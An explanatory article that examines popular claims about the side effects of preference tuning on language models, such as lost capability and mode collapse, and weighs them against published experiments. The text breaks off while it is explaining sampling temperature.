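# Popular claims about the side effects of preference tuning, and what the evidence shows

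## How preference tuning works and how its effects can be isolated

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgments of which of two or more answers is better. These judgments may come from people or from another AI model. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with ChatGPT in late 2022, and the developers of most leading chat models have used some version of it since.

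People commonly make five claims about preference tuning: that it damages a model's abilities, makes its outputs alike, makes its confidence a poor guide to whether it is right, makes it wordy, and teaches it only style. The first and last claims seem to conflict, since training that changed only style should not make a model worse at arithmetic. All five attribute an effect to preference tuning, but a chat model also goes through other kinds of training that could be responsible.

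### From base model to assistant

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by choosing one token after another. Developers first train it only to predict the next token, using trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, answers George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based charities and some facts about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI made from that base model, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

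Both models produced the right name, so they differ in what they do with a prompt. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls the underlying problem an objective mismatch, because the base model is trained to match the statistics of text, while a user wants some goal met. Developers often can't train a model directly on the user's goal because nobody can write a formula for it. The paper's example is a request for something funny.

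Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The model still predicts the next token, but the examples are now conversations, with markers showing who is speaking. Developers usually train it only to predict the tokens of the answer, so that it learns to reply to users and not to write their questions. Later developers followed the pattern of OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers, and fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Two years later, the SFT data for Tülu 3 contained about a million examples, most of them written by other AI models.

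SFT shows the model one answer per prompt and pushes it toward that answer token by token. It doesn't show which other answers would have been nearly as good or which would have been terrible. Preference tuning, the usual next step, works on whole answers and always includes a worse one. Chaudhari and colleagues contrast copying behavior that people approve of with trying to infer the goal behind their approval. This inference assumes that a number can express how well an answer meets the goal and that a neural network can learn to produce that number.

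### Preference pairs and the reward model

Preference tuning uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer was preferred. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, gives the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One answer begins with the Apollo program culminating in a successful lunar landing, and the other begins with people building a special rocket. Most raters would pick the second answer, and they could do so in seconds even if they couldn't write a good explanation for a child themselves.

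Developers collect such pairs in various ways. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. Today another language model often does the judging, so data described as "human feedback" can contain few human judgments. Some developers decide in advance which model's answers will count as preferred. For SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3, two openly documented model families, Lambert reports that the preferred answers came from a large Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a very small Qwen 3 model.

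In RLHF proper, the developers next fit a reward model to the pairs. This is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that puts out a single number, the reward, for a given prompt and answer. To connect those numbers to recorded choices they use a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), then

P(A wins against B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

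Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))], so the probability depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring answer should be chosen about 73 percent of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

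The reward model learns whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones in the pairs. It will learn to favor accuracy and clarity if the raters cared about them, but it can also learn length bias, a preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies.

### What RLHF aims at

Once the reward model is trained, the developers use it to score the language model's answers to new prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used PPO (proximal policy optimization) for this stage, with about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, since the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors.

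A stand-in has weak spots. Pushed hard enough, a language model will drift toward text that scores well and that no person would want, a failure that researchers call over-optimization. The usual protection is a KL penalty, a charge for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of the model it started from. The full objective is to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

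KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over answers written by the new model, of the logarithm of (new probability / starting probability). It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model favors answers that the starting model rarely gave. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The starting model is normally the SFT model, so the penalty keeps the final assistant close to the SFT model and only indirectly close to the base model.

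This objective has an exact ideal solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work and build on. For each prompt, the best possible model gives every answer the probability

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. The proof is short. Put the reward and the penalty under one average, and the objective for a given prompt rearranges into β log Z − β × KL(new model ‖ the distribution just given). The new model has no influence on Z. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is largest when the new model matches that distribution exactly.

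An invented example illustrates the formula. Someone asks for a dog name, the starting model can suggest only three, and the reward model scores Bella one point above the other two.

| Name | Starting probability | Reward | After tuning, β = 1 | After tuning, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 60% | 1 | 40% | 3.5% |
| Bella | 30% | 2 | 54% | 96% |
| Biscuit | 10% | 1 | 7% | 0.6% |

At β = 1, Bella becomes more likely than Max, but the model's outputs are about as varied as before. At β = 0.25, the model outputs Bella nearly every time, even though the preference pairs and the reward model have not changed. Because Max and Biscuit receive the same reward, Max stays six times as likely as Biscuit. A name with a starting probability of zero would stay at zero regardless of its reward.

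So the objective amplifies differences in reward, and amplifies them a lot when the penalty is weak, but it does not by itself imply that a model must become repetitive. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) points out that this amplification can turn even a slight majority among annotators into a strong preference for the majority's view. (Its β is the inverse of the penalty strength, so a large β there corresponds to a small β here.) Rafailov and colleagues give preserving variety as one reason for the penalty. A real training run only approximates the ideal, because it works from a limited sample of answers and stops when the developers stop it.

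### DPO: the same target without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of the separate reward model by reading the solution backwards. If the ideal model equals the starting model reweighted by the rewards, then the two models together reveal what the rewards must have been:

reward = β × log(new probability / starting probability) + β log Z

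Z depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two answers' rewards, so Z cancels out and we don't need to compute it by summing over every possible answer. The resulting formula for the probability that A beats B involves only the two language models.

DPO measures how much the probability of the preferred and rejected answers in a stored pair has changed since the start of training, then adjusts the model to widen the difference between the two changes. The adjustment is large when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order and small when it ranks them correctly. Developers can run DPO with ordinary supervised-training software, which is a large part of why it has been popular in open models since late 2023.

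RLHF and DPO share the same ideal, but they may have different side effects. RLHF scores answers that the model itself writes during training, while standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, which other models may have written. DPO also trains the model only to widen the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Lambert describes how both probabilities can fall, with the rejected answer's falling further, so that probability moves to answers that nobody compared. Nobody seems to know how much this matters in practice.

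### RLVR, which is not preference tuning

Many developers add a further stage, which Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tülu 3*. The model attempts a task with a checkable result, such as solving a math problem or writing a program, and earns the reward only if the final number is right or the program passes its tests. RLVR uses no preference pairs or learned reward model.

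People confuse RLVR with RLHF because both names include "reinforcement" and both methods can use the same algorithms, but their hazards differ. RLHF optimizes a learned estimate of what people like, whereas RLVR optimizes the result of a check, on the narrower set of tasks where a check exists. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models have removed the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, from their long RLVR runs. If a model has drifted far from its SFT version, most of that drift may therefore have happened during RLVR.

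The stages also don't always come in the order SFT, preference tuning, RLVR. DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that made RLVR famous in 2025, went through a little SFT, extended RLVR, a second and larger round of SFT on filtered outputs, and a last stage that mixed checkable rewards with preference-based ones. By 2026 several developers were training specialist models, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and then distilling them into one model. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4. A model trained this way has no single point that separates before preference tuning from after.

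### "RLHF did it"

People who say that RLHF made a chatbot dull or overconfident have often compared it with a base model, or with their memory of one. The term encourages this comparison because it is often used for more than preference tuning. Ouyang and colleagues described their whole procedure, including SFT on written demonstrations, as fine-tuning with human feedback. In early 2023, most discussion of post-training used the name RLHF, and Lambert writes that the term "colloquially has become synonymous with multiple overlapping approaches".

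The right fix for a fault depends on which training stage caused it. Suppose a model gives everyone the same three recipes because its SFT examples contained only those three. Better SFT examples would fix this, but strengthening the KL penalty in the later RLHF stage would, if anything, make it worse, because the penalty would hold the model closer to the SFT version that had the fault.

### Which comparison supports which conclusion

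Comparing a base model with the finished chat model shows how post-training as a whole changed the model's behavior. That may be enough for someone choosing between the two, but it doesn't show which stage caused the change. The base model may also have already received some of what people think of as post-training. In *Olmo 3*, for example, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in the later part of base training.

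A stage comparison is more precise because it compares checkpoints (saved versions of one model) from just before and just after a single training stage. For years outsiders could rarely do this, because companies released only the finished model. Some open model families now come with a checkpoint for every stage. Lambert and colleagues published Tülu 3 in three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters), each with its base, SFT, DPO and final RLVR versions, and Olmo 3 has a similar set. Anyone using such a set has to check which checkpoint each stage started from. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) notes that the SFT checkpoint of the smaller Olmo 3 Instruct model was trained from the SFT checkpoint of its reasoning counterpart, Olmo 3 Think, rather than from the base model, so the step from base to Instruct SFT contains two rounds of training.

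Even when it is clear which checkpoint was trained from which, comparing stages of Tülu 3 tests the method and the data together, because each stage used its own kind of both. If answers get longer between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, the cause may be DPO itself, or the preferred answers in those pairs may have been long. The result may also depend on the earlier stages, since DPO might have had a different effect on a different SFT model.

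To test a cause, researchers have to change one ingredient and hold the rest fixed. Ouyang and colleagues did this when they trained one version of InstructGPT with plain PPO and another with some of the original base-model training mixed in, so that the objectives differed by one term. Dierking and colleagues designed their whole study this way. They took everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism, and trained copies of the same model toward one end or the other. Then they varied the number of training steps, the strength of the penalty, or the share of preference labels they had deliberately flipped (25 or 45 percent). If behavior changes when only one factor changes, that factor is the cause, at least in that setting. The finding may not apply to a commercial assistant, which is trained on many things at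 once rather than a single question of values, and Dierking and colleagues say they did not set out to describe deployed models.

### Data, scale and evaluation confounds

A confound is another difference that could explain a result as well as the suspected cause. Three kinds come up often in research on preference tuning. The examples here are invented.

A data confound occurs when the content of the training examples causes an effect that is attributed to the training method. Suppose a company tunes a model on preference pairs that are almost all in English, and the model's French gets worse. The cause could be preference tuning itself or the mostly English data. To find out, the company could use just the preferred answers from the same pairs for ordinary SFT and check whether the model's French gets equally worse.

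A scale confound occurs when an effect found at one model size is assumed to hold at others. For example, a student might apply DPO to a model with one billion parameters, see its arithmetic scores drop by a fifth, and conclude that preference tuning harms arithmetic. Someone else might then use the same preference pairs on a model seventy times larger and see no drop. DPO did cause the drop in the smaller model, but the student's general conclusion doesn't hold for the larger one.

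An evaluation confound is a difference in results that comes from the way the models were measured, so the property being tested may not have changed. For example, a quiz program might accept only a single letter as an answer. The base model, shown a few solved questions first, follows their pattern and answers "B". The chat model writes a sentence explaining why B is correct, and the program marks it wrong.

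This last kind is hard to avoid when one of the two models is a base model, because the two models need different prompts to give usable answers. Ouyang and colleagues recognized that prompts written for InstructGPT probably put plain GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they also tested on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. They gave GPT-3 a helpful introductory text as well, chosen after two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best one. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) addresses the same problem in a stage-by-stage study of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Its base models were unstable when asked questions directly, so the study gave them three example answers before each question. Base models copy the formatting of examples as readily as the opinions in them, so the study ran these models twice, once with the lists and bold type left in the examples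 and once with that formatting removed.

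## Does preference tuning make models less capable?

In February 2023 Microsoft limited conversations with its new Bing chatbot to five turns and stopped the chatbot from discussing itself. Some users who had grown fond of it complained on Reddit that Microsoft had "lobotomized" it, and Benj Edwards repeated the word in an Ars Technica headline. A cap on conversation length is a product setting and requires no training, but people were soon using the word to describe what RLHF supposedly does to language models in general.

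Sébastien Bubeck, then a researcher at Microsoft, made a more specific claim in a talk at MIT the following month. He had tested GPT-4 before its release, partly by asking successive versions to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in code. He said the drawings got better as OpenAI kept training the model, then got worse once OpenAI began training it for safety.

Saying that preference tuning "lobotomized" a model implies that the model lost knowledge or skill. But people also say this when a model scores lower on some test, refuses to answer, or hedges or lectures by default where it used to reply plainly. These changes can happen separately. Lost knowledge should stay lost however the question is asked, so if a few worked examples in the prompt bring back the right answers, the model still had the knowledge and had only stopped showing it by default. A refusal gives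 no evidence either way about what the model could have answered.

A change in how a model answers can easily look like a loss of ability. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that nobody could accurately predict this, since the result depended on the ball's size, weight, density and other factors. GPT-3, the base model, had answered that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in. RLHF is unlikely to have erased the knowledge needed to answer the question. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged because their instructions told contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

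### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

By the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. Peter Welinder, a vice president at OpenAI, denied it and suggested that heavy users were noticing faults they had missed before. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) then compared the March and June versions of the model. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6 percent to 2.4 percent. The share of its programs that ran without changes fell from 52 percent to 10 percent.

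Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, replied within days. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that answered "prime" every time would have scored 100 percent. They also tried composite numbers and concluded that both versions were mostly guessing, with the March version tending to answer "prime" and the June version "composite". The programming result came from a change in formatting. The June version had started putting marks around its code that make it display neatly on a web page, and the test tried to run the marks along with the code. Narayanan and Kapoor argued more generally that a model's behavior can change a great deal without any change in its capability.

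Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers to the test and found that accuracy still fell, from 84 percent to 51 percent. They attributed part of the drop to the June version often failing to work through the problem step by step when prompted to. That is a problem for anyone whose software relied on the old behavior, but it doesn't show that the model had lost the ability to work step by step.

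None of this tested preference tuning. Both versions of GPT-4 had already been through RLHF, and OpenAI did not say what it had changed between them, so the difference could have come from any kind of further training.

### GPT-4's exam scores before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides more direct evidence. It compares the GPT-4 base model with the model after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. Each prompt began with solved questions and explanations, and the model then wrote its own explanation and chose an answer. The base model averaged 73.7 percent and the RLHF model 74.0 percent.

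Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average, falling on 15 exams and rising on 13. SAT Math fell from 91.4 to 86.2 percent and AP Microeconomics from 90.0 to 76.7, while GRE Quantitative rose from 57.5 to 67.5 and AP Chemistry from 58.3 to 71.7. Someone could therefore quote one exam to argue that RLHF made GPT-4 worse at mathematics, or another to argue that it made it better. But the exams are short. The fall in SAT Math amounts to three of 58 multiple-choice questions, and the rise in GRE Quantitative to four of 40. A score near 60 percent on 40 questions has a standard error of almost 8 points, and OpenAI sampled the explanations with some randomness, so many of these changes could be due to chance.

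The average gives each exam the same weight, so 25 questions from a school mathematics competition count as much as 1,080 from a self-assessment program for doctors, where the score fell from 77.9 to 74.7 percent. Weighting every question equally makes little difference, with the RLHF model getting about 8 fewer answers right out of more than 3,300.

OpenAI left out the free-response questions because it saw no fair way to compare the two models on them. It elicited essays and worked solutions by giving the model the question as an instruction, which probably favored the model that had learned to follow instructions. Leaving these questions out was sensible, but it limits the comparison to multiple-choice questions that the models answered after seeing examples. A model could score just as well on those and still get worse at open-ended tasks, such as drawing a unicorn.

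It also compares a base model with a finished one. OpenAI did not disclose its training data or describe its method in detail, so a loss in one stage and a gain in another could have cancelled out. The tie is still evidence against a large overall loss of the knowledge that these exams test. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability comes mainly from pretraining. The superficial alignment hypothesis, discussed in a later section, extends that view to nearly all ability. RLHF clearly affected GPT-4's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy, which has its own section.

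### InstructGPT's alignment tax

A year earlier, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had found that InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests. They called this an alignment tax, a loss of ability on other tasks caused by training a model to be helpful or safe. The scores below are for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF plus pretraining data |
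|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (judging what follows from a passage) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for part of the decline. It lowered scores by about 5 points in translation and by 5 points on HellaSwag, where the RLHF model scored slightly higher than the SFT model. On DROP, the SFT model did as well as GPT-3 and only the RLHF model did worse. Ouyang and colleagues started RLHF from a variant of the SFT model trained with some pretraining data mixed in, so the SFT scores aren't exactly the scores from before RLHF.

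The remedy in the last column, which mixed some of the original base-model training into RLHF, gives a cleaner comparison. It recovered the whole loss on SQuADv2 and most of it on DROP and translation, and the contractors liked the answers as much as before. Ouyang and colleagues also tried simply strengthening the KL penalty, raising it to 100 times the default on the smallest model. The reward fell sharply, and the SQuADv2 and DROP scores still didn't fully recover, probably because the penalty measures only changes in the model's answers to the prompts used for RLHF. Customers' requests for brainstorming and marketing copy don't include much French news, so the model can get worse at translating it without increasing the penalty much.

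It is harder to say how much of the alignment tax was lost ability, because the size of the gap depends on the prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues left out the worked examples, the DROP score was 27.5 for GPT-3, 15.8 for the SFT model and 13.1 after plain RLHF. Adding the pretraining mix raised the RLHF score only to 15.2. With examples, the SFT model matched GPT-3, so it could evidently do the task but needed to see what kind of answer was expected. The test measures word overlap with a reference answer. If the reference is "25 to 44", a model that writes "People aged 25 to 44 were the second largest group" gets about half the points for a correct answer. Examples closed only some of the gap for the plain RLHF model, which still trailed GPT-3 by 7 points on DROP and 13 on translation.

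The tests also covered little of what customers used the models for. Classification and question answering made up about 18 percent of their requests, against 57 percent for open-ended writing and brainstorming. The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-3's answers to it were both true and informative 25 percent of the time, and plain RLHF, the same training that made the model worse at translation, raised that share to 75 percent.

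### Do large models escape the tax?

A month after the InstructGPT paper, researchers at Anthropic published almost the opposite result. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to models of many sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, and averaged their scores on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. The small models' scores fell, a loss the researchers called "severe". The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher after RLHF when the prompt contained no examples, and about the same when it did. An earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), had reported that milder interventions did not compromise the performance of large models.

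Bai and colleagues did not use SFT on written demonstrations, so their result is better evidence about preference tuning itself than the GPT-4 exam results are. The gain disappeared once the base model saw a few examples, so tuning probably helped the model show an ability it already had rather than giving it a new one. Their programming experiment is consistent with this. They applied RLHF to models already trained on Python code, using conversations that contained hardly any code. The largest model got better at writing Python functions, but the untuned code model did slightly better still when its prompt included a couple of code examples.

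The large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, which measures recall of facts from memory.

Bai and colleagues warned that studying alignment only in small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. They also noted that the crowdworkers in their study had given feedback on answers written by 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models were learning from text quite unlike their own. This mismatch, rather than their size, may explain why small models lost more capability. The test format may have contributed too, since listing the answer choices in the prompt raised the scores of large models and lowered those of small ones.

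InstructGPT's scores don't show the tax shrinking with size. With examples in the prompt, plain RLHF lowered SQuADv2 scores by 11 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 10 points at 6 billion and 18 points at 175 billion. In translation the losses were 10, 6 and 13 points. Some of the disagreement between the two teams probably comes from their choice of tests, because InstructGPT lost most where it had to write out an answer, and Anthropic's tests were mostly multiple choice. But both teams used HellaSwag, and after RLHF the score fell for OpenAI's largest model and rose for Anthropic's. The two teams also used different data, base models and versions of the training procedure, and nobody has run an experiment to find out which of these differences mattered.

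### More reward, more forgetting

Later researchers could study the tax more closely because they had open models and Anthropic's preference data. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter base model. They fine-tuned it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, then applied a simple form of RLHF. The model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model selected the best one, and the researchers trained the model to imitate it. They then repeated the process with the updated model.

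They measured the tax against the SFT model, which isolates the effect of the RLHF stage, and tracked it throughout training. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Common-sense scores rose at first and fell later, so whether RLHF appeared to help or hurt common sense depended on when training stopped. Ouyang and colleagues had seen a related effect in a small InstructGPT model, whose DROP and SQuADv2 scores were initially higher than GPT-3's but fell below them when the team doubled the length of RLHF.

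Lin and colleagues then compared ways of reducing the forgetting, among them stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights and training only a small set of added weights. Everything that reduced the tax also gave up some reward. The best trade came from averaging the model with its former self, weight by weight:

averaged weights = (1 − α) × weights before RLHF + α × weights after RLHF

where α runs from 0 to 1. This beat nearly all the alternatives, and a refined version that used different proportions in different layers also worked on Mistral-7B, a model about twice the size. InstructGPT's remedy did less well here. Lin and colleagues replayed up to four times as much pretraining data as they had RLHF data, and plain averaging still won on two of their three groups of tests. They point out that even this much replay covered only about 0.01 percent of what the model had originally read.

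### What the 2026 studies add

Two studies from 2026 found that the loss of capability still occurs in more modern models, but both suggest that it is less of a fixed consequence of preference tuning. They start from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which Meta and Alibaba had already post-trained, so they measure the effect of an extra round of tuning on a narrow dataset.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained both models on 10,000 safety examples, using either SFT or DPO (*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, February 2026). In the table below, IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, such as a word limit. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and StrongReject measures how well a model resists harmful requests.

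| Test | Llama at start | Llama, SFT | Llama, DPO | Qwen at start | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 67.3 | 57.1 | 41.2 | 64.3 | 57.3 | 63.2 |
| MMLU | 71.1 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 73.5 | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| StrongReject | 56.6 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 44.8 | 90.5 | 63.6 |

DPO damaged Llama far more than SFT did, lowering its instruction-following score by 26 points. For Qwen, SFT did the damage and DPO did almost none. SFT also changed Qwen's safety behavior more than DPO did, but the two methods made Llama about equally safe, so a larger loss of capability did not always come with a larger change in safety. Knowledge held up better than instruction following in every case, so most of the loss was in how the models responded to requests.

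Sun and colleagues also repeated the DPO experiment on smaller Qwen models. IFEval fell from 22.6 to 16.1 at half a billion parameters, from 54.7 to 52.5 at 3 billion, and by only a point at 7 billion. The losses shrank as model size increased, which agrees with Bai and colleagues. But the Llama model, which is larger than any of these, lost more than all three combined.

Their explanation is interference. Training changes a model's weights in whatever direction improves the safety examples fastest, and some of that direction may also make the model worse at something else. To a first approximation, a small step changes the loss on another task by

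change in loss ≈ (gradient for that task) · (step)

where the dot is an inner product, which is zero when the two directions are perpendicular. So Sun and colleagues estimated gradients from a few hundred general examples, subtracted from each safety step the part that pointed along them, and took the step that was left. With this change, Llama's IFEval score after DPO was 63.8 instead of 41.2 and its MMLU score was back to its starting level. Its StrongReject score was 85.9 instead of 97.7. Most of the lost ability, then, was not something the model had to give up to become safer, though some safety did go with the repair. The older remedy of mixing in general data also protected IFEval, but left StrongReject at 57.3, about where it started.

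In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (August 2026) varied the training data while leaving DPO unchanged. They used Anthropic's 2022 preference pairs and averaged scores on five tests: MMLU, IFEval, science questions, programming and school mathematics. Training Llama on all the harmlessness pairs lowered its average from 76.9 to 71.4. Training it on a random 5 percent of the pairs lowered the average only to 75.8, and the model still made about four fifths as much progress in learning the preferences. Qwen lost 1.5 points with all the data and 0.7 with the random sample. Much of the drop in scores in this experiment came from training on more pairs than the model needed.

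Some pairs also did more harm than others. Kim and colleagues compared the per-token probabilities that the starting model gave to the preferred and rejected answers. They sorted the pairs into five equal groups, from those where the two probabilities were nearly equal to those where one was much higher, and trained a separate copy of Llama on each. Training on the first group lowered general ability by 0.08 points. Training on the last lowered it by 3.48 and taught the model less about the preferences. They reason that if the model already rates the preferred answer as much more probable, more training changes the weights without benefit, and if it rates the rejected answer as much more probable, reversing that takes a large change. Pairs whose answers differed greatly in length were harmful too, with a loss of 2.19 points in the most unequal group, compared with 0.38 in the most equal.

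Kim and colleagues chose 5 percent of the pairs on these two grounds, avoiding pairs whose wording resembled the general tests. This cut Llama's loss on the harmlessness data to 0.9 points, only slightly better than with the random sample. The larger benefit was that the model learned the preferences better than it had from the full set.

This dataset is an odd choice for these models. Language models from 2022 wrote the answers, and crowdworkers picked the better of two. Llama 3.1 could probably have written a better answer than either. It would not be surprising if learning to tell apart these replies, which contained very little mathematics or programming, made a model worse at both.

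### Preference tuning that raises scores

By contrast, the developers of Olmo 3 built their preference data to improve ability. Ettinger and colleagues published scores after each stage of post-training for two kinds of model: Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which reasons at length first. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter versions, with the Instruct model taken from the updated 3.1 release. The last stage is mostly RLVR, but an AI judge scores some of the answers.

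| Test | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO | Instruct, final | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Think, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| MMLU | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 |
| IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 |

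DPO raised the Instruct model's MATH score by 12 points and its programming score by 14. Think gained less because it had less room to improve. Both sizes of Think also got slightly worse at following exact instructions after DPO, and the 7-billion-parameter versions had a few other small drops, such as 94.4 to 92.4 on MATH for Think. A drop of about a point on IFEval, the instruction-following test, is weak evidence of a real decline, because Ettinger and colleagues found that scores typically vary by about 0.9 points between runs of the same model. They also report the 32-billion-parameter Think model's drop after DPO inconsistently, as 3.3 points in one place and 1.4 in another.

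Most of the pairs matched a strong model's answer with a very weak model's, so they contrasted good reasoning with bad. Ettinger and colleagues tried further SFT of the Think model on the strong model's answers alone, and it made the model worse. The answers became useful when each was paired with a worse one. This is good evidence that the comparison itself improved the model's abilities in this case.

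These results don't show that preference tuning raises scores by default, because Ettinger and colleagues filled their data with mathematics, science and code, tried several learning rates and dataset sizes, and chose the checkpoints that did best on these tests. They also found that stopping early mattered, which agrees with what Lin and colleagues saw in a much smaller model. Ettinger and colleagues did not run the base models on the same tests, so we can't tell from the scores how much capability the models had already lost during SFT.

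PopQA comes closest to testing for lost knowledge, since its questions are about people, places and works, many of them obscure. Scores rose after DPO and fell after the final reinforcement learning stage in all four models, Instruct and Think at both sizes. The 7B Instruct model scored 16.5 before preference tuning, 20.7 after DPO and 14.1 after reinforcement learning. These changes are far larger than the variation between runs, which is under 0.2 points. But they may partly reflect response length, because a response counts as correct if it contains the expected answer anywhere, and a model that writes more has more chances to mention it.

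## The 2022 report of mode collapse that was wrongly attributed to RLHF

Mode collapse is when a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers when many would be acceptable, which can happen without the model losing its abilities. The name comes from an older kind of image generator that sometimes learned to draw only a handful of pictures. The belief that RLHF causes mode collapse in language models owes much to a blog post about a model that, as it turned out, OpenAI had not trained with RLHF.

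The pseudonymous author, janus, worked at Conjecture, an AI alignment startup, and published the post in November 2022. It was originally titled *Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF* and is now titled *Mysteries of mode collapse*. It compared davinci, OpenAI's GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a newer OpenAI model that followed instructions.

### What janus observed

When janus asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied that there is no one answer to this question. It often gave the next token a probability above 99 percent, while davinci's replies varied widely. janus first suspected that OpenAI had trained the model to answer controversial questions inoffensively, and that the model was overgeneralizing this to an uncontroversial question about insects.

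A second case did not fit that explanation well. Earlier in 2022, a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, had said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and had a lawyer. janus asked text-davinci-002 to continue a story told by the lawyer, in the clipped style of the forum 4chan. In almost every continuation, the narrator walked out within a few lines. OpenAI's training data probably did not contain many stories of this kind, let alone many with that ending.

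The best-known observation involved random numbers. Given the prompt "Tell me a random integer between 0 and 100", davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. text-davinci-002 put far more on 97 than on any other number. Across other prompts, its most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of about 10 to 70 percent, compared with about 1 percent under an even spread. People are bad at picking random numbers too, so janus also tried prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. text-davinci-002 then gave the highest number the most probability. Its distribution was fairly flat, and flatter than davinci's, when the prompt looked like a Python programming session.

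Some readers thought the model was just running at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before it picks a token:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/T)

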